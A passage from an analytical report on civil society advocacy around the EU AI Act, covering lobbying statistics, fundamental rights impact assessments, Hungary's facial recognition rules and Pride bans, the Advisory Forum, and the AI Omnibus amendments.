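*Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the digital industry declares about €151 million a year for lobbying the EU, based on a count by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Ten companies and associations account for €49 million of this. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Agence Europe, 2025) puts the total at €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, the year of the trilogue. The 2023 total is about 70 times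 Liberties' entire income in 2024.

A newer count, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), puts lobbying spending at €73 million, but covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. Their spending has risen 58% since 2020. Meta alone declares more than €10 million.

Companies also had more meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Corporate interests accounted for 66% of such meetings with members of the Parliament that year, up from 56% in 2019–2022, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. In the latest figures, which cover meetings on all subjects in 2025, companies had 40% of the meetings with commissioners' private offices, business associations 29% and non-governmental organisations 16%.

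These counts have several weaknesses:

- **They cover too much.** The spending figures include lobbying on every EU law, not just the AI Act.
- **They compare different things.** Companies declare what they spend on lobbying, whereas non-commercial groups have had to declare their whole budget since 2021. Liberties' lobbying budget is therefore smaller still.
- **The register is voluntary and often wrong.** After LobbyControl and its partner complained about suspicious entries from all industries in 2025, the register's staff made or obtained corrections worth €47.7 million. Only €2.5 million of this was spending that companies had left out. The rest was overstatement.
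- **They leave out some lobbyists.** The 2026 count excludes law firms and lobbying consultancies, to avoid counting the same money twice. Police forces and interior ministries don't declare budgets for influencing EU law at all.

The last gap matters most here because, if the Council was decisive on policing and migration, company spending explains little of what the coalition lost on those issues. The figures are more relevant to Article 6 and the rules on foundation models, but even there they measure effort and access rather than results.

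### Rival groups with different fears

Non-profit groups were split over what the law should prioritise. Fenner (2026), in *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, compared the arguments of one very active organisation from each side. Established digital rights groups treated fundamental rights as the most urgent issue. Newer groups, based in the United States and specialising in AI, mainly wanted protection against existential and systemic risks, meaning catastrophes that very capable AI systems might cause. In an earlier version of the study, Fenner attributed the difference to the groups' institutions, organisation and funding.

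Fenner expects one view of risk to win out over the other because civil society has so little room to influence EU policy. The adopted Act doesn't quite fit this prediction. It includes fundamental rights impact assessments and also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The two camps may still have competed for attention. In the last weeks of the trilogue, the dispute over foundation models took up much of the negotiators' time while the rights groups were trying to save the bans.

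### Credit for the impact assessments

Liberties' analysis and the coalition's, both from April 2024, share a sentence saying that "we successfully convinced EU institutions of the need for" fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). Karolina Iwańska of ECNL contributed to both, which probably explains the match. Liberties did not help write the coalition's analysis, so the "we" in its own paper probably means the wider coalition.

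The order of events supports the claim. The Commission's proposal had no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the coalition asked for one in November 2021, and the Parliament added it in 2023. Pop also notes in *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI* that more than 120 groups had raised concerns about rights before the Parliament improved the text.

But the idea of fundamental rights impact assessments was older than the campaign. The Commission's own expert group on AI recommended them in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Corporate Europe Observatory describes that group as dominated by industry, so the idea had support well beyond rights organisations. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights also recommended them in 2020, and data protection law already required a similar check on risky uses of personal data. The Parliament also had its own aims. *AI and Democracy*, a study of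 the Parliament's committee reports, finds that a distinct political vision lay behind its work on the Act, in which AI required a new model of democratic government.

The coalition more likely helped turn a familiar recommendation into a legal duty than convinced the institutions that it was needed. Persuasion is harder to show for the Council, which had no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in its own position and accepted one in a bargain, something it could do without being convinced.

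Liberties separately claims in its 2024 annual report that it took "a leading role" in influencing the Act's development and implementation, but the evidence for this is weaker. The activities it lists include an online event, a response to a consultation on general-purpose AI, and the analysis with ECNL and ECF, which it published after the Parliament had approved the text.

Better evidence of the coalition's effect would be a clause that followed its wording and that no official adviser had proposed, or drafts from before and after a meeting with its members. Testimony from a negotiator who had opposed FRIAs would be stronger than thanks from an ally. Some of this evidence may never have been written down. Interviewees told Ki and colleagues that groups sometimes reached parliamentary assistants through WhatsApp, after years of building contacts, and one said the effect of advocacy was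 hard to measure.

The coalition's influence may be easier to see in the duty to consult affected people than in fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) as a whole, because companies and governments had little reason to ask for that duty. The same is true of the accessibility rule in Article 16, for which the European Disability Forum had campaigned. Negotiators removed the consultation duty but kept the accessibility rule, which imposed costs on providers without limiting police powers.

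## Enforcing and defending the law after adoption

After 2024, Liberties and its partners had to persuade the Commission to enforce the AI Act while trying to stop the EU's legislators from weakening it. Their first major enforcement case came from Hungary, where Liberties could rely on its member HCLU for knowledge of the law and police practice.

### Hungary's Pride ban

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament amended its laws on assemblies, minor offences and facial recognition within 24 hours and without public debate. The changes, which took effect on 15 April, let police ban any gathering that broke section 6/A of the child protection act, which since 2021 had prohibited showing or promoting homosexuality or gender change to children. Anyone who attended a banned gathering committed an infraction, an offence less serious than a crime, and risked a fine of up to €500. Organisers faced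 up to a year in prison.

The parliament also extended the authorities' use of facial recognition from infractions punishable by detention to all infractions, including jaywalking. Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025) explains that marchers could not lawfully hide from the cameras, because covering one's face at an assembly is a crime in Hungary.

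Police began issuing bans in May. According to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026), the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, overturned three of them because the police lacked evidence, but upheld others. Winning in court did little for the organisers, since the police usually issued a new ban within days. The Hungarian chapter of Liberties' *Rule of Law Report 2026* (2026) says that the Kúria "systematically" upheld the bans, but the three rulings it cites are the three that overturned bans.

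Budapest's city council held Budapest Pride as a municipal event on 28 June, and an estimated 300,000 people marched despite a police ban. About 10,000 joined a banned march in Pécs on 4 October.

### The argument under Article 5

Liberties, EDRi, ECNL and HCLU made the legal case against Hungary's facial recognition rules in a joint analysis in April 2025, which EDRi published as *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*. The ban on live, or "real-time", remote biometric identification in Article 5 of the AI Act has no exception for minor offences. The groups therefore had to show that the Hungarian system works in real time and that police use of it would count as law enforcement under the Act.

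Hungarian police can identify a face in two ways. In the standard procedure, they send a picture to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, which compares it with a register based on photographs from identity cards, passports and driving licences. Two experts must independently agree on a match. For infractions, the police can use "automatic comparison" instead. They submit a still image directly to the system, which returns codes for the five closest matches, and then decide which may be the suspect.

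The Act counts identification after a short delay as real-time, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. If an officer takes a still from footage of a march and identifies someone ten minutes later, while the march is still going on, the identification is real-time by that test, even though the software handles only still images. If the officer runs the same picture the next morning, the identification is retrospective, which the Act treats as high-risk but doesn't ban.

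The groups said they were assuming that police could open infraction cases on the spot and connect to the system during a march, and they asked the authorities to confirm this. HCLU sent information requests between March and July 2025. The authorities refused to disclose even the software's brand or accuracy, and HCLU complained to the data protection authority. Euronews (2025) reported that experts doubted whether the government had the technical resources to monitor the march at all.

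Whether this counts as law enforcement is also debatable, because Article 5 refers to criminal offences and attending a banned march is only an infraction. The groups pointed out that Hungarian data protection law includes infractions in its definition of law enforcement. But that definition lists infraction proceedings separately from criminal ones, so it doesn't show that Hungary treats the two alike. The groups had a stronger argument when they cited the EU's Court of Justice, which considers an offence's nature and penalty as well as its name. They also noted that organising a banned march is a crime, and that cameras looking for the organisers would capture everyone else's face too.

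Even if all of this is right, it shows that Hungarian law permits a prohibited use, not that the police have carried one out. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that people saw facial recognition vans at both marches. But the authorities announced they would not open infraction cases against people who attended Budapest Pride, so there may be no fined marcher whose case could show how the police used the system.

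### Three appeals to the Commission

On 16 April 2025, 24 organisations, including Liberties, HCLU, ECNL, EDRi and Amnesty, asked the Commission to seek an interim measure, a court order that would protect the marchers until judges had ruled on the law. Their letter, FIDH's *Urgent European Commission action needed* (2025), set a deadline of 27 May, when the organisers of Budapest Pride had to notify the police. The groups suggested that the Commission either use its case against the 2021 child protection law, already before the Court of Justice, or start a new one.

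ECNL coordinated the next appeal, issued on 24 June and signed by 47 organisations, including Liberties (text available from the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works). The signatories asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings, the procedure by which it takes a member state to court for breaking EU law, and to obtain technical details from Hungary, since the information requests had failed. They also called the amendments the first known violation of the Act's prohibitions. That was premature, because the march was still four days away and nobody had shown that the police had used the system in real time. The next day, AlgorithmWatch (2025) and other groups launched a petition for a full ban on face recognition in public spaces.

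Liberties was more prominent in the third appeal, on 29 September. Its director at the time, Balázs Dénes, signed *Civil Society Calls on Commission to Act* (2025) for Liberties, alongside ECNL, EDRi and HCLU. By then they had a better test case in the Pécs march, an ordinary assembly that fell fully within the new rules. Budapest Pride had been a municipal event, which arguably put it outside the assembly law. The groups asked for infringement proceedings, an expedited procedure and interim measures.

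In March 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission would not hesitate to act, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. A spokesperson later said that the law's legality would depend on whether police used facial recognition live or retrospectively, Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reported. By spring 2026 the Commission was still "assessing the reply" from Hungary, but the only source for this is a blog post, TrueQueer's *Hungary Charged Its Own Capital's Mayor for Organizing Pride*.

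The Commission does not appear to have opened proceedings over Hungary's use of facial recognition, which ECNL wrote in 2026 "remains unchallenged". Uncertainty about how the system works gave the Commission a reason for caution, but it was in a much better position than HCLU to demand an answer. In December 2025 it began infringement proceedings over Hungary's media rules, so it was not avoiding legal disputes with the country altogether.

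### After the Hungarian election

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament on 12 April 2026, ending Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power. Nine days later, the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's 2021 child protection law broke EU law. Wahl (2026) notes in *Hungary* that the court had never before found a breach of the EU's founding values, which are set out in Article 2 of its treaty. The case did not concern facial recognition, and the Commission had started it in 2021, long before the Pride appeals.

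Prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor and the organiser of Pécs Pride in early 2026 but dropped the charges in June. On 13 October the parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The police's power to ban marches depended on those provisions, so the police have probably lost most of their grounds for bans. Rights advocates still want the government to review other discriminatory provisions, as Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports.

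The facial recognition rules cover every infraction and do not depend on the child protection law, so the October vote didn't repeal them, and they appear to be still in force. ECNL wants the new government to repeal them and says it will support litigation if they stay. The groups may find the rules harder to campaign against than a ban on a Pride march, because they are a general police power that a friendlier government has inherited.

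If the Commission decides that the Hungarian system is retrospective, the groups will also have to wait longer for the rules on high-risk systems. In *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, Liberties expected those rules to take effect in 2026, but the AI Omnibus has postponed them.

### Spyware

The AI Act is of little help against spyware, which governments often defend on grounds of national security. In 2024 Liberties and a group of organisations called the Spyware Working Group wrote an open letter asking the EU for more transparency and accountability, and for a legal framework that would ban the production, sale and use of spyware until adequate protections were in place. Liberties says in its annual report that it co-authored this letter, but elsewhere in the report it says that it "co-signed" a civil society statement on spyware. If these are the same document,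 Liberties' role is less clear.

The EU's Media Freedom Act, adopted that year, restricts the use of spyware against journalists. It doesn't give activists and opposition politicians the same protection, although the letter also expressed concern about politicians and human rights defenders. Liberties had lobbied for the Act and wanted national governments to go beyond its minimum standards.

The EU does not appear to have adopted the wider ban. In its 2026 chapter on Hungary, Liberties was still asking the Commission to respond firmly to secret surveillance and spyware wherever people lacked effective safeguards and remedies.

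### The Advisory Forum

Article 67 of the AI Act creates an Advisory Forum through which companies, researchers and civil society advise the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It is the only formal body that gives civil society this role. Applications closed in September 2025, but by April 2026 the AI Office had not announced the members.

That month, 30 organisations, including Liberties, and five individuals signed a letter coordinated by ECNL. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* reproduces it. The signatories complained that the AI Office and the AI Board were settling questions about bans and high-risk systems largely between themselves, and that groups without contacts in Brussels, particularly those working with the communities most affected by AI, had little chance to contribute. They also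 said that groups with uncertain funding needed a timetable to plan their staffing.

The AI Office created the Forum in June, possibly in response to the letter, but the selection was already months late. The Forum came too late to take part in the negotiations on the AI Omnibus.

ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that 36 of the 174 members represent organisations registered as non-profit, and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups working for rights and the public interest. That figure may include trade associations, which can also register as non-profit, and may leave out academics who share the groups' concerns. Either way, rights groups are heavily outnumbered, so much of their influence depends on how the Forum votes and forms its working groups. In July, the Forum had not yet settled its rules of procedure or chosen co-chairs.

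Karolina Iwańska of ECNL has a seat on the Forum. It is unclear whether Liberties has one, but it can at least work through ECNL, which sent the Commission recommendations on the Forum's rules on behalf of a group of rights organisations and researchers.

### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission was preparing a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, which it presented as simplification. Before it published the proposals, 127 organisations, including Liberties, ECNL, EDRi and several trade unions, issued a statement, Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*. They asked the Commission to stop reopening the AI Act and the EU's data protection laws, enforce the existing rules, and give civil society and affected communities a real part in the process.

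The groups warned that the Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act would let developers exempt their systems "unilaterally and secretly". The Act already allowed developers to exempt systems unilaterally, but required them to register those systems. The Commission proposed to delete that requirement, which would have left journalists and authorities with no list of exempted systems to check.

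By April 2026 the Parliament and the Council had each agreed its position and were about to start trilogue negotiations. On 15 April, EDRi and 40 other organisations, including Liberties, sent the open letter *Safeguard the AI Act*. They asked the institutions to reject the AI Omnibus entirely, partly because the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public adequately. They also explained which changes worried them most.

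The legislators adopted the amendment anyway, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems on the Act's list of risky uses, such as policing and hiring, and the later one to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

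| Demand | Result, or positions before the trilogue |
|---|---|
| Leave the AI Act closed | Lost |
| Apply the high-risk rules without delay | Lost; postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Keep full registration of exempted systems | Parliament and Council both wanted to keep registration, with fewer details |
| Let rights bodies request documents directly | All three institutions wanted to restrict this |
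| Leave the rules on AI in products alone | Parliament wanted changes |

The groups probably had most success on registration. Once the Parliament and the Council both opposed the Commission's proposal to delete the registration requirement, the deletion had little chance of being adopted in the trilogue. But both institutions wanted database entries to omit the reason for each exemption and the countries where the system is on sale. If a vendor decided that its software for sorting benefit claims was harmless, a welfare rights group might find the product in the database but not the vendor's reasons, which it would need to challenge the decision.

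Rights bodies are national authorities, such as equality bodies, that check whether AI systems violate people's rights. The groups feared that the restriction on these bodies would stop them from demanding documents directly from a company or a police force. The restriction probably survived, since no institution opposed it.

The case for delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so companies would otherwise have had to redesign products before knowing what would satisfy the authorities. That is a good argument for delaying providers' technical duties but a weaker one for delaying fundamental rights impact assessments, because a welfare office doesn't need an engineering standard to work out whom its software might harm.

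For businesses, however, a postponement brings limited relief, because they still have to prepare for most of the duties. A medical device manufacturer, for instance, must follow both the AI Act and the EU's rules on medical devices. The Parliament's changes to Annex I, which lists the product laws covered by the Act, would have reduced this overlap. The groups objected that these changes would weaken protection in medical AI. They also doubted that the changes would simplify anything, since the Commission would have to adopt thirteen further acts.

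The amendment also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Neither the November statement nor the April letter had asked for it. If legislators had rejected the whole amendment, as the April letter urged, they would have had to introduce the ban another way.

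### The data proposals

The Commission put its changes to data protection and privacy law in a separate proposal, so the adoption of the AI Omnibus did not settle them. In the November 2025 statement, the 127 groups had said they expected this proposal to weaken the rule that stops companies and governments from constantly tracking what people do on their phones and other devices. They pointed to an investigation that found brokers selling location data that revealed EU officials' home addresses and people's visits to clinics and places of worship.

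The groups also feared that changes to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, would let companies judge their own compliance and make it easier to train AI systems on personal data. These changes could affect people the AI Act does not protect, because data protection law applies to ordinary software as well as AI. The coalition issued another appeal about the data proposals on 19 November 2026.
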